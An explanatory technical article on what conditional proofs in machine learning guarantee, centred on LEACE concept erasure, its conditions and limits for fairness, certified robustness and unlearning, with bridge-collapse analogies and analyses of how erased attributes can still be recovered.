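# Conditional Proofs Read as Safety Guarantees: Concept Erasure, Certified Robustness and Certified Unlearning

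## What does a conditional guarantee promise?

A conditional guarantee is a proved statement of the form "if these conditions hold, this property holds". Machine learning researchers have proved such statements about image classifiers, the internal workings of language models and the deletion of personal data from trained models. The usual alternative is testing, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that surviving a test shows only that a particular attack failed, and stronger attacks later broke many published defences. A proof covers a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but its practical value depends on the conditions.

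A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets using examples called training data. A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, larger for worse predictions, and training searches for parameters that make the average penalty small. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A downhill search on such a function can't get stuck at a low point that is higher than the lowest one. A representation is the list of numbers into which a model converts an input on the way to its output. A norm measures the size of such a list. For instance, the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

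The choice of norm determines what counts as a small change. For images with pixel values from 0 to 255, Cohen and colleagues show that the same L2 budget allows a change of 255 to one pixel, 80 to each of ten pixels, or 8 to each of a thousand.

### The parts of a theorem

A theorem about a model has four parts: the object it describes, the conditions, the adversary class (the set of attackers or predictors that the theorem covers) and the property proved. The guarantee for randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed, is an example. The object is a new classifier that makes many noisy copies of an input, uses an existing classifier to label each copy, and returns the most common label. The conditions are that the noise is Gaussian and equally wide in every direction, and that the leading class wins the vote by a known margin. The adversary class contains every change to the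 input whose L2 norm is below a computed radius, and the property is that none of these changes alters the prediction.

The theorem holds regardless of how the existing classifier works, so the method suits very large networks. But a company that certifies the smoothed classifier and then, to save time, deploys the original without the noisy vote has no guarantee, because the theorem applies only to the smoothed classifier.

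Getting from the theorem to the world takes a further step. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write that step down for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines such as cars and robots in which software controls physical parts. They separate an abstract guarantee, which concerns a mathematical model and the data used to design it, from an operational guarantee, which concerns the real machine in its surroundings. An assumption connects the two:

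*abstract guarantee holds for the model* + *assumption holds for this deployment* ⇒ *operational guarantee holds for the machine*

If the assumption fails, the theorem remains true but no longer supports the claim about the machine, although the machine may still behave well.

Proposals for proving whole AI systems safe also offer conditional guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a guarantee that relies on a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover effects that the world model omits.

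Impossibility results are conditional too. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved that a filter on a language model's outputs can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. The theorem assumes that the model can produce any finite string. If outputs have a maximum length, an exact filter can exist. Amer, Kinczel and Long also ask anyone who offers an assurance to specify which rules and circumstances it covers, and to separate what has been proved from what has been measured and what is only expected.

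### Three families

Concept erasure edits a model's representation so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from it. For example, a model that guesses professions from biographies often also encodes the subject's gender, which its owner may want to remove. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, the best-known method with a proof. After the edit, no linear predictor (one that takes a weighted sum of the representation's entries and adds a constant) recovers the attribute better than a constant guess does, a property called linear guardedness. The guarantee does not cover predictors that combine the entries in more complicated ways. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) aim to cover those predictors too, but their theorem requires that the erased representation be statistically independent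 of the attribute and that the two together suffice to rebuild the original representation exactly. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees their training procedure will reach that state.

Certified robustness is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels them. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input below a stated size, called the certified radius, alters the predicted class. Randomized smoothing produces certificates by sampling, while other methods calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that an altered input could produce inside the network. Each certificate covers only one input, so the same classifier may have a large radius around one photograph and none around another.

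Certified unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model, with a proof that the result is statistically hard to distinguish from a model trained without that data. The demand is partly legal, since European data protection rules give people a right to erasure, and deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it. Retraining from scratch on the retain set, the examples that are kept, would remove the deleted data's influence but often takes too much computation. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) developed a method that needs less computation for linear models with a convex loss. One corrective step removes most of the influence of the forget set, the examples to be deleted, and randomness added during training masks the rest.

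Methods called "unlearning" offer different kinds of assurance. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) divides them into three groups. Exact methods match retraining, certified methods come within a stated statistical distance of it, and heuristic methods have no proof. Most certified methods require a convex loss or a single best set of parameters, and large neural networks generally have neither. Only a few recent certificates avoid both requirements.

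### Optimal and safe

An optimal method is the best of the candidates considered for one objective. It is safe only if the harm does not occur. Readers can easily mistake "optimal" for "safe", especially when a method is called "provably optimal".

LEACE is optimal in that, among all edits that consist of a linear map and a shift and that achieve linear guardedness, it makes the smallest mean squared change to the representation. Fairness is not part of that objective. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations that BERT, a language model, computes for short biographies, and measured the gap between women and men in how often a classifier correctly recognised members of a profession. Across professions, this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they fitted a new classifier to the edited representations, its accuracy was slightly higher (78.1% against 77.3%), but the gap rose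 to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement. The edit was the same and the theorem still applied, but linear guardedness makes the average representations of women and men equal over the whole dataset, whereas the gap compares women and men within a profession.

A closed form is a formula that replaces a search. It gives the optimum directly, without the risk that a search may stop too early or depend on its starting point, and anyone can recompute it. It is also fast. LEACE ran about a hundred times faster than a rival that works by repeated small adjustments. But the result is only as accurate as the numbers put into the formula. LEACE needs averages and covariances, which in practice come from a sample of data. The formula for the smoothing radius needs the probability of each class under noise, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate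 these probabilities by running the classifier many times, so the certificate a user receives has a small, adjustable chance of being wrong.

The smoothing radius is optimal only in the sense that it is the largest radius provable from the underlying classifier's class probabilities alone, because some classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer just beyond it. The answer of the particular classifier in use may well stay the same at greater distances.

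Most unlearning certificates are sufficient bounds, so meeting them is enough for the guarantee but may be more than it requires. Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that their corrective step leaves behind, then observe that this limit may be too loose for smaller datasets and derive a tighter one from the data. The leftover error is zero, and the masking randomness unnecessary, only for least-squares regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) shows that many methods add more noise than they need. They add enough for the worst possible dataset, when enough for the worst deletion given the data that actually stay would do. For example, removing a few numbers from the worst dataset can move its median across the entire permitted range, but if the remaining numbers lie close together around the middle,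 the median can barely move. A loose bound therefore reduces accuracy without making the certificate false, and a method's failure to qualify for a certificate is weak evidence that it leaks.

### Four ways a true theorem can mislead

Bridge engineers have worked with conditional guarantees for much longer than computer scientists have. US federal regulations define a load rating as an analysis of the vehicle load a bridge can safely carry, based on the bridge's plans and supplemented by measurements from inspections. Even if the arithmetic is flawless, the bridge may be unsafe in four ways, each with a counterpart in machine learning: the proved property doesn't cover all of the harm people fear, a condition is false, nobody has checked a condition, or the bridge in use differs from the one in the calculation.

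A conditional guarantee can cover a narrower property than its users assume. After the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed as a major safety issue that the guidance on load ratings left out gusset plates, the steel plates that join the beams. An engineer could follow the guidance and rate every beam correctly without learning whether the joints would hold. In machine learning, *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with the same confidence. Every input gets a certificate because no change can alter the prediction, but the classifier is useless. The theorem covers stability, while users tend to assume the certified prediction is correct. An attacker may also rotate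 a picture, and a certificate with a limit stated in an L2 norm may not cover that change, even when it is obvious to the eye.

Computer-checked proofs do not close this gap. Lean, a widely used proof checker, checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement. *AutoAssumption* (2026), a paper on searching for better algorithms by varying their assumptions, acknowledges that a person still has to confirm that the statement means what researchers in the field take it to mean.

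The 26-ton weight limit on Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge, which collapsed in 2022, relied on a false condition. Inspectors had assumed 3 inches of asphalt in their calculations, but investigators found about 6 inches, according to the Pittsburgh Union Progress (2024). The extra asphalt added to the weight the bridge carried at all times. The NTSB's *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse* describes this as one of three errors in the load rating. The others concerned holes and lost steel in the legs and the legs' resistance to buckling. The NTSB concluded that a rating with all three errors corrected would have led the city to close the bridge.

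The theorem of Simai and colleagues assumes that the attribute to erase is independent of everything else worth keeping. This is clearly false for biographies, because women and men are unevenly spread across professions. Simai and colleagues call the condition idealized and report that, in a simulation, small departures from it did correspondingly small harm. That result is useful evidence, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

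The same bridge illustrates an unchecked condition. Contractors had failed to mark its legs as fracture-critical, the label for steel parts whose failure could bring down a bridge, so the legs never had the close, hands-on inspections that the label triggers. An unchecked condition may be true, but a reader of the paperwork cannot tell. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024. Only 8.5% of the labels they gave to assumptions concerned sensing, estimation or perception, though safety often depends on what a machine can detect, and explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare. They found that authors seldom state assumptions precisely enough to test. A typical assumption is that the data a system receives in use follow the same distribution as the data used to design it, which someone would have to check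 with a statistical test.

Finally, the thing in use may differ from the thing in the calculation. The designers of a pedestrian bridge at Florida International University, which collapsed in 2018, had relied on deliberately roughened concrete surfaces. Informed Infrastructure's *Load, Capacity Calculation Errors, Inadequate Peer Review Led to Pedestrian Bridge Collapse* reports that the construction plans were inconsistent about where the roughening was necessary. The collapse had other causes, but a builder following those plans could have built a different bridge from the one the engineers had calculated. Software can also differ from the mathematics behind it, because proofs about models usually concern real numbers with unlimited digits, while computers round nearly every result. Cullen and colleagues point to differential privacy, the privacy standard from which certified unlearning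 takes its definition, where researchers have built attacks that exploit rounding errors in programs that implement correct mathematics.

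## What does LEACE prove?

Researchers erase concepts from a model's representations either to make its predictions fairer or to find out how it works. An employer that screens CVs with a model may want scores that don't depend on gender. A linguist who wonders whether a language model relies on parts of speech can erase them from one layer and measure how much worse the model predicts missing words. In both cases, the edit should remove the concept and change little else. If it also destroys unrelated information, the screening model becomes less accurate, and the linguist overestimates how much the language model relies on parts of speech.

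### Erasure before LEACE

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction in the representation that the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until no classifier beats guessing the most common class. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. But every round deletes at least one more dimension, and for the biographies they used 300 rounds on BERT's representations.

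Later methods needed fewer deletions. RLACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), sets up a game between a projection that hides the attribute and a linear predictor that tries to recover it. Removing a single dimension was enough to hide gender from linear predictors. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022), computes the covariance between representation and attribute and deletes the directions where it is largest. Mean Projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), deletes only the direction between the average representations of two groups, which hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. These papers did not prove that Mean Projection or SAL achieves linear guardedness, but *LEACE* later proved it for both, provided that SAL deletes enough directions.

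The choice of erasure method can change a scientific conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment that had used INLP to erase parts of speech from BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. The damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, which did only mild damage up to layer 8. A researcher using only INLP would therefore have misidentified the layer where BERT relies most on part of speech.

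### Why equal averages are enough

Let X be the representation, a list of d numbers, and let Z be the attribute, which falls into one of several classes, all of which occur. A linear predictor of Z outputs b + AX, where A is a grid of weights and b is a list of constants. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

That is a claim about infinitely many predictors and infinitely many losses. Belrose and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to each of the following, where E[ ] stands for an average:

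- Every class has the same average representation: E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for each class i.
- Every entry of X has zero covariance with Z, so neither tends to rise in a straight line with the other.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

To see why equal averages imply guardedness, take any linear predictor and any convex loss L:

E[ L(b + AX, Z) ] ≥ E[ L(b + A·E[X | Z], Z) ] = E[ L(b + A·E[X], Z) ]

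The inequality comes from applying Jensen's inequality within each class: the average of a convex function's values is never less than the function's value at the average. This step needs the loss to be convex. It also needs the predictor to be linear, because otherwise the average prediction in a class need not equal the prediction at the class average. The equality holds because the class averages are all the same. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always outputs the constant b + A·E[X], so the linear predictor can't have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

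The conclusion does not hold for nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a feature is always 0 for one class and equally often −1 and +1 for the other. Both classes average 0, but squaring the feature separates them perfectly.

LEACE's guarantee also depends on the loss being convex, even for linear rules. Suppose X is a single number. In class A it is −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise, and in class B it is +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so a logistic regression, which has a convex loss, can do no better than a constant guess. But the rule "B if X is positive" is right 90% of the time. Its rare mistakes are so far on the wrong side that a convex loss penalizes them enough to cancel the gains from its correct answers, whereas accuracy counts every mistake equally. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined guarding by accuracy, which LEACE doesn't guarantee. LEACE's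 definition is closer to the one in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), which concerns the information that a given family of predictors can extract.

In the other direction, it is enough to consider cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression. It penalises a predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. The best constant guess gives each class its overall frequency, pᵢ. If no linear predictor improves on that guess, then moving any weight slightly away from zero can't lower the loss, so the slope of the loss in every weight must be zero there. For the weights that feed class i, the slope is pᵢ(E[X] − E[X | Z = i]). Since pᵢ isn't zero, the average of X within each class must equal its overall average.

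The covariance between X and membership of class i is the same expression with its sign reversed, so it is zero in exactly the same cases. For an attribute with two classes, the research group EleutherAI shows that the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two class averages, where p is the frequency of one class. Anyone can therefore check guardedness on a dataset by comparing the two averages, each a list of d numbers. The equivalence has uses beyond erasure, such as in *MidSteer* (2026), which builds on it to steer generative models by controlling covariances.

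### Whiten, project, unwhiten

LEACE is limited to affine edits, r(x) = Px + b, where P is a linear map and b is a shift. If C is the covariance between X and Z, the covariance after the edit is PC, so the edited representation is guarded if and only if PC = 0. Many edits satisfy this condition, including P = 0, which removes all information about X. LEACE is the one that minimises the mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖².

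The best shift leaves the overall mean of X unchanged. To find P, we first whiten the data by multiplying the centred representation by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. We then rotate them so that only the first few covary with Z.

Every entry of the original representation is a weighted sum of these coordinates, and every entry of the edited one is a weighted sum with new weights. Guardedness forces the new weights on the first few coordinates to be zero. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change is just the sum of the squared differences between old and new weights. It is smallest when all the other weights stay as they were. The solution is therefore to whiten, delete the coordinates that vary with Z, and undo the whitening:

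r(x) = x − W⁻¹ Q W (x − E[X])

Here Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions spanned by WC. (If X doesn't vary at all in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) With two classes whose averages differ by δ, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The first bracket is, up to scale, the least-squares prediction of the class from x. LEACE thus estimates the attribute from the representation and subtracts a corresponding multiple of δ.

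Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point on a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. But guardedness fixes only the direction in which points must move and leaves open where they land. LEACE uses that freedom, and its projection is usually oblique, meaning that points do not move at a right angle to the line, plane or equivalent they land on.

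A small example, similar to one in *LEACE*, makes the difference visible. Let Z be +1 or −1 with equal chance, let N be an independent standard normal number, and let X = (Z + N, N). The second entry contains nothing about Z, but it does reveal the noise in the first. The ingredients of the formula are

Σ = [2 1; 1 1],  Σ⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2],  δ = (2, 0)

with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix. They give r(x) = (x₁ − (x₁ − x₂), x₂) = (x₂, x₂), so the edited representation is (N, N). Only the first entry has changed, by exactly Z, and the mean squared change is E[Z²] = 1. The orthogonal projection sets the first entry to zero and gives (0, N), at a mean squared change of E[(Z + N)²] = 2. Both edits move points horizontally. The orthogonal one moves them to the vertical axis, while LEACE stops at the diagonal, which is nearer on average because the two entries tend to rise and fall together.

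In this example, (N, N) is completely independent of Z, so no predictor, linear or nonlinear, could recover the attribute. In general, the theorem guarantees this only for linear predictors.

### What "optimal" ranges over

Among affine edits, the same P minimises the mean squared change for every norm that comes from an inner product, so a user needn't decide how to weight the entries. But some non-affine edits are smaller. EleutherAI derived the smallest edit among all functions of the representation. It has the same form as LEACE, except that it uses the best possible estimate of the attribute instead of the linear one. This estimate is hard to obtain in high dimensions, so a user would have to train a neural network to approximate it.

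A user who knows the true label of every example can make the edit even smaller by subtracting according to the label, but this smaller edit may hide less from a neural network. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The edit depends on the label, so it can add information about the label to the representation in a nonlinear form. Ordinary LEACE can't do this, because it computes its edit from the representation alone.

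Sometimes the size of the change makes no difference. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier refitted afterwards makes identical predictions with either one, provided that the loss has a single minimum and training does not penalise large weights. In the example above, a new linear classifier can use only multiples of N, whether it receives (N, N) or (0, N). LEACE's advantage over SAL appears when the classifier is not refitted, or when its training penalises large weights.

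The smallest squared change does not necessarily preserve what the user cares about. Holstege and colleagues erased gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model, and tested whether it still used factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". Before the edit, a one-unit rise in a word's factual gender score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.02. That factor fell to 7.68 after LEACE, 3.50 after SAL, and 13.43 after SPLICE, their own method, which also keeps the covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. All three methods cut the reliance on stereotypes by a similar amount, but LEACE removed much of the factual gender information that the researchers wanted to keep, though less than SAL did.

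### The conditions

"No linear classifier can recover the attribute" is true under five conditions:

1. The predictor is linear and receives only the edited representation. Neural networks can often recover an attribute that LEACE has erased. Even a chain of linear classifiers may escape the theorem, since the probabilities that a logistic regression with several classes outputs can leak the attribute to a second classifier. An attacker who also knows each person's profession can fit a separate predictor for each one, which the theorem doesn't cover either.
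2. The loss is convex. Accuracy doesn't qualify, as the 90% rule showed, and He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make the same point about measures of how well a score ranks people. For an attribute on a continuous scale, such as age, the guarantee covers only squared loss.
3. The averages and covariances in the formula are those of the whole population. In practice they come from a sample, and the guarantee is then exact for that sample and approximate for new data. A common check is to train a linear classifier on the edited sample and confirm that it performs at chance. He and colleagues point out that this outcome is true by construction, so it is no evidence about new data.
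4. The labels are correct. For an attribute with two classes, random mistakes are less harmful than one might expect. If annotators mislabel a fixed share of each class regardless of the text, the measured difference between class averages shrinks but keeps its direction, and the formula gives the same edit. Systematic mistakes change the direction. EleutherAI gives the example of labels for truth that reflect human misconceptions, or a model that relies on a different concept that merely correlates with the labelled one.
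5. The data in use follow the same distribution as the data behind the formula. If a company fits the edit on online biographies and applies it to CVs, women's and men's average representations may differ in a new direction, which the edit leaves in place. Ravfogel and colleagues stated a similar condition for INLP and called it hard to achieve in practice.

In interpretability experiments, describing the edited model as "the model without gender" also assumes that gender has a neutral value. The theorem doesn't need this assumption, since LEACE only makes the class averages equal. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, calls erasure ill-defined for gender or occupation because nobody has a neutral value to return to. It applies LEACE only to a dataset on disease detection, where a symptom can be absent.

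### Guardedness and fairness

The BERT biography experiment, in which the gap between women and men shrank and then largely returned, tests how guardedness affects fairness. Belrose and colleagues edited only the final-layer representations and left BERT's parameters unchanged. Logistic regression could then predict the subject's gender no better than chance. RLACE came close to that result with a small edit, and INLP did not.

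The gap is a difference in true-positive rate, the share of a profession's members whom the classifier recognises. They combined the gaps across professions using the root mean square, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

| | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

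Before refitting, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. But the theorem holds equally in the last two rows, so it can't explain the small gap. The gap of 0.084 is for one particular classifier, and a company that retrains its classifier after the edit, as many would, should expect a gap closer to 0.158.

Guardedness implies that every linear score has the same average for women and for men, which is one kind of fairness. The shares of women and men who pass a threshold can still differ. In the example with the 90% rule, both classes average 0, but 10% of class A and 90% of class B are above 0.

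Equal averages over the whole dataset can also conflict with equal treatment within a profession, which is what the gap measures. In a dataset of 100 nurses, 80 of them women, and 100 surgeons, 20 of them women, a linear score for "nurse" might give nurses 10 points more than surgeons of the same sex. If women and men in the same profession scored alike, with surgeons at 0 and nurses at 10, the average would be 8 for women and 2 for men. Guardedness requires equal averages, so men must score 6 points more than women in the same profession. For a task with two classes, He and colleagues prove that if the task and the attribute are associated, a representation that keeps a linear signal for the task can't be linearly guarded both overall and within each class. With 28 professions, as in the biographies, the differences could in principle cancel out, but LEACE doesn't ensure that they do. A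 refitted classifier can use any gender differences that remain within professions if they improve its accuracy.

Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender could remain recoverable among nurses even when the dataset as a whole was guarded. They therefore trained each round's gender classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. On BERT's representations, this version of INLP reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. In contrast, He and colleagues adapted the LEACE formula to equalise averages within each class of the task, giving up guardedness over the whole population. Someone who wants fairness within professions should choose that target before choosing a method. But even equal averages within a profession don't guarantee equal true-positive rates, which depend on how many people fall on each side of a threshold.

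### The limits its authors state

Belrose and colleagues claim only linear erasure. They conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can edit a representation so that every nonlinear predictor of the attribute fails while the rest of the content survives. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, which no feasible method could find. Earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure used kernels, which are nonlinear measures of similarity, and protection against one kernel tended not to carry over to others.

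They also leave open whether their extension of LEACE to every layer of a language model works for concepts narrower than parts of speech, and whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly. If the extension works poorly in practice, they suggest working on methods that change how a particular model is trained. Those methods would lose the main advantage of erasure, which is that it can be applied to any kind of model after training.

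## Can an erased concept still be recovered?

An erased concept can often be recovered, because an attacker doesn't have to respect the conditions of LEACE's theorem. They can use a neural network, chain several linear classifiers, target people outside the sample used to compute the erasure, or compare only people who share a profession or a diagnosis. These methods vary greatly in how much they recover.

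### Nonlinear predictors

Suppose the edited representation is a single number that follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 0 in each of two equally large groups. Its standard deviation is 1 in group A and 3 in group B. The averages are equal, so a logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess. But numbers far from 0 mostly come from group B. The two curves cross where

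exp(−x²/2) = ⅓ · exp(−x²/18)

which gives x² = (9/4) · ln 3, or |x| ≈ 1.57. The rule "B if |x| is above 1.57" is right for 88.4% of group A and 60.0% of group B, or 74.2% overall, and no other rule does better. Even a cutoff on one side only, "B if x is above 1.57", is right 62.1% of the time. That rule is linear, but LEACE's theorem doesn't cover accuracy.

He et al. measured how well nonlinear predictors recover an erased attribute from real representations. They used CelebA, which contains 202,599 face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. Four image models turned the photographs into representations, LEACE erased one attribute at a time, and attackers who knew the attribute for some people tried to infer it for others. The score was AUROC, the probability that an attacker ranks a randomly chosen person with the attribute above one without it, so 0.5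 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression reached 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, while a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

### Chains of linear classifiers

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* shows that a linear classifier trained on a guarded representation can still pass the attribute on if it has several classes. Every linear score has the same average in each group, which is why several earlier papers, including *Null It Out*, had assumed that no linear classifier could do this. But a classifier with several classes computes one linear score per class and picks the largest, which is not a linear step.

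For example, four clusters of points could sit at the corners of a square. The clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to group A, and those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to group B. Both groups average (0, 0), so the data are linearly guarded. A linear classifier with four labels can identify each point's corner. A second linear classifier can use those labels to learn which corners belong to which group, and so identify the group every time. The paper proves that the same construction works whenever flat boundaries divide the data into regions that each contain only one group.

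The chain is safer with two labels. If both classifiers make hard yes-or-no decisions, their combination is also a classifier of that kind, so a representation guarded against such classifiers stays guarded. LEACE doesn't provide that kind of guardedness, because its guarantee covers only convex losses, which exclude hard decisions. In the bell-curve example, a first classifier that outputs only whether x is above 1.57 reveals enough to guess the group correctly 62.1% of the time.

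The paper also tested chains on BERT's representations of biographies, after RLACE had hidden gender from linear predictors. When the researchers trained both classifiers together to recover gender, four to eight intermediate labels were enough to recover nearly all of it. These labels had no connection to professions, because training selected them for how much they revealed about gender. Ordinary classifiers that told two professions apart revealed much less, so the danger is greatest when an attacker controls the first classifier.

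### People outside the sample

LEACE's guarantee is only approximate for people outside the fitting sample, and He and colleagues estimate the error with a rough calculation. Let n be the number of people in the sample, p the share who have the attribute, and d the number of entries in the representation. In whitened coordinates, the measured difference between the group averages equals the true difference plus a sampling error, and each entry of that error has a variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). LEACE deletes the measured direction. All that remains of the true difference is the sampling error in the other d − 1 directions, whose squared length is about

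(d − 1) / (n · p(1 − p))

This expression depends on the number of dimensions relative to the sample size, not on the strength of the original signal. Erasure therefore leaves no more of a very clearly encoded attribute than of a fainter one, provided that both are strong compared with the sampling error.

If both groups follow normal distributions, the formula can be used to estimate the highest AUROC a linear attack could reach. With 768 entries and 10,000 people, half of whom have the attribute, it is about 0.65, and with 100,000 people it falls to about 0.55. A real attacker would usually do worse because they would have to find the leftover direction from their own data. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, so a company shouldn't quote it as a bound.

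A hospital that releases a fixed set of representations can avoid this error by fitting the formula on exactly those representations, but this isn't possible for a company whose model keeps receiving new inputs.

### Recovery within a task

Suppose a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It doesn't want to reveal which patients had a chest tube, because a tube is evidence of past treatment. But doctors use chest tubes to treat pneumothorax, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can already guess fairly well who had one. He and colleagues call this imputation, and no edit to the representation can prevent it. They focus on what the representation adds, which they call conditional leakage. This is how well an attacker can tell patients with a tube from patients without one when all of them have the same diagnosis.

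The medical data are 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 show pneumothorax, 1,423 show a chest tube, and 1,253 show both. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The difference, β ≈ 0.77, measures how closely the task (pneumothorax) and the attribute (chest tube) are associated. Predicting tubes from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of (1 + β)/2, or 0.886.

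The proof that the two kinds of linear guardedness conflict is short. Take any linear score, and let its average be g₁ for images with pneumothorax and g₀ for images without. If the representation is guarded within each diagnosis, these averages are the same whether or not there is a tube. The average score over all images with a tube is then g₀ + 0.88(g₁ − g₀), and over all images without one it is g₀ + 0.11(g₁ − g₀). The two differ by

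β · (g₁ − g₀)

Guardedness over the whole population requires this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀ for every linear score, so the representation contains no linear signal for pneumothorax. An edit that guards the whole population must therefore either destroy that signal or leave a difference between patients with the same diagnosis.

On the X-rays, LEACE reduced a linear detector's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. Before the edit, the detector recognised pneumothorax better in patients with a tube than in patients without one, but afterwards it did worse in patients with a tube. An attacker who knew the diagnosis and could use either logistic regression or a neural network could still identify tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. With logistic regression alone, the attacker reached 0.606.

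Some of that linear leak came from sampling error and some from the conflict itself. To separate them, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same representations the hospital would release, so population-wide guardedness held exactly. Logistic regression still reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among patients with it.

The leak can occur even when the task label and the attribute are unrelated. Suppose the two are independent coin tosses, and the representation is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The representation is statistically independent of the attribute, so no predictor can recover the attribute from it alone. But someone who also knows the task label can work out the attribute with certainty.

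He and colleagues used CelebA to test pairs of attributes with many degrees of association. They fixed 100 pairs in advance, treating one attribute in each as the task and the other as sensitive, and 85 pairs had enough photographs of every combination. The association ranged from almost none to 0.684, for smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label reached an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the image model. Measured as the excess over chance, 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. Most of this leakage was nonlinear. For CLIP, one of the four image models, logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.579, rising to 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest association, as expected from the proof.

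These attributes are stand-ins for sensitive ones, since few people would mind others knowing that they were smiling. The medical evidence involves a sensitive attribute, but it covers only one pair of attributes, and only 170 X-rays show a tube without pneumothorax. The proof doesn't depend on either dataset, but the size of the leak could be quite different at another hospital.

Some edits make the erased concept easier to recover. Orthogonalization, a method proposed for medical images, uses each patient's true label to subtract the average difference between patients with and without tubes. Part of that difference exists only because patients with tubes tend to have pneumothorax, so subtracting it creates a new difference among patients with the same diagnosis. For one medical image model, a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes within diagnoses rose from 0.803 on the unedited representations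 to 0.946 after orthogonalization.

### Why a probe at chance proves nothing

A probe is a classifier trained on a representation to test whether it contains an attribute. A linear probe must perform at chance on the data used to fit LEACE. The best logistic regression there gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. He and colleagues got 0.5 for every pair of attributes, every image model and every data split, even when a neural network easily recovered the attribute. The check can expose a bug in the code, but a correct implementation passes it on any dataset, so passing is not evidence about leakage.

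Testing the probe on new people is better because the test can then fail. But it still measures only one kind of predictor and does not take the task label into account.

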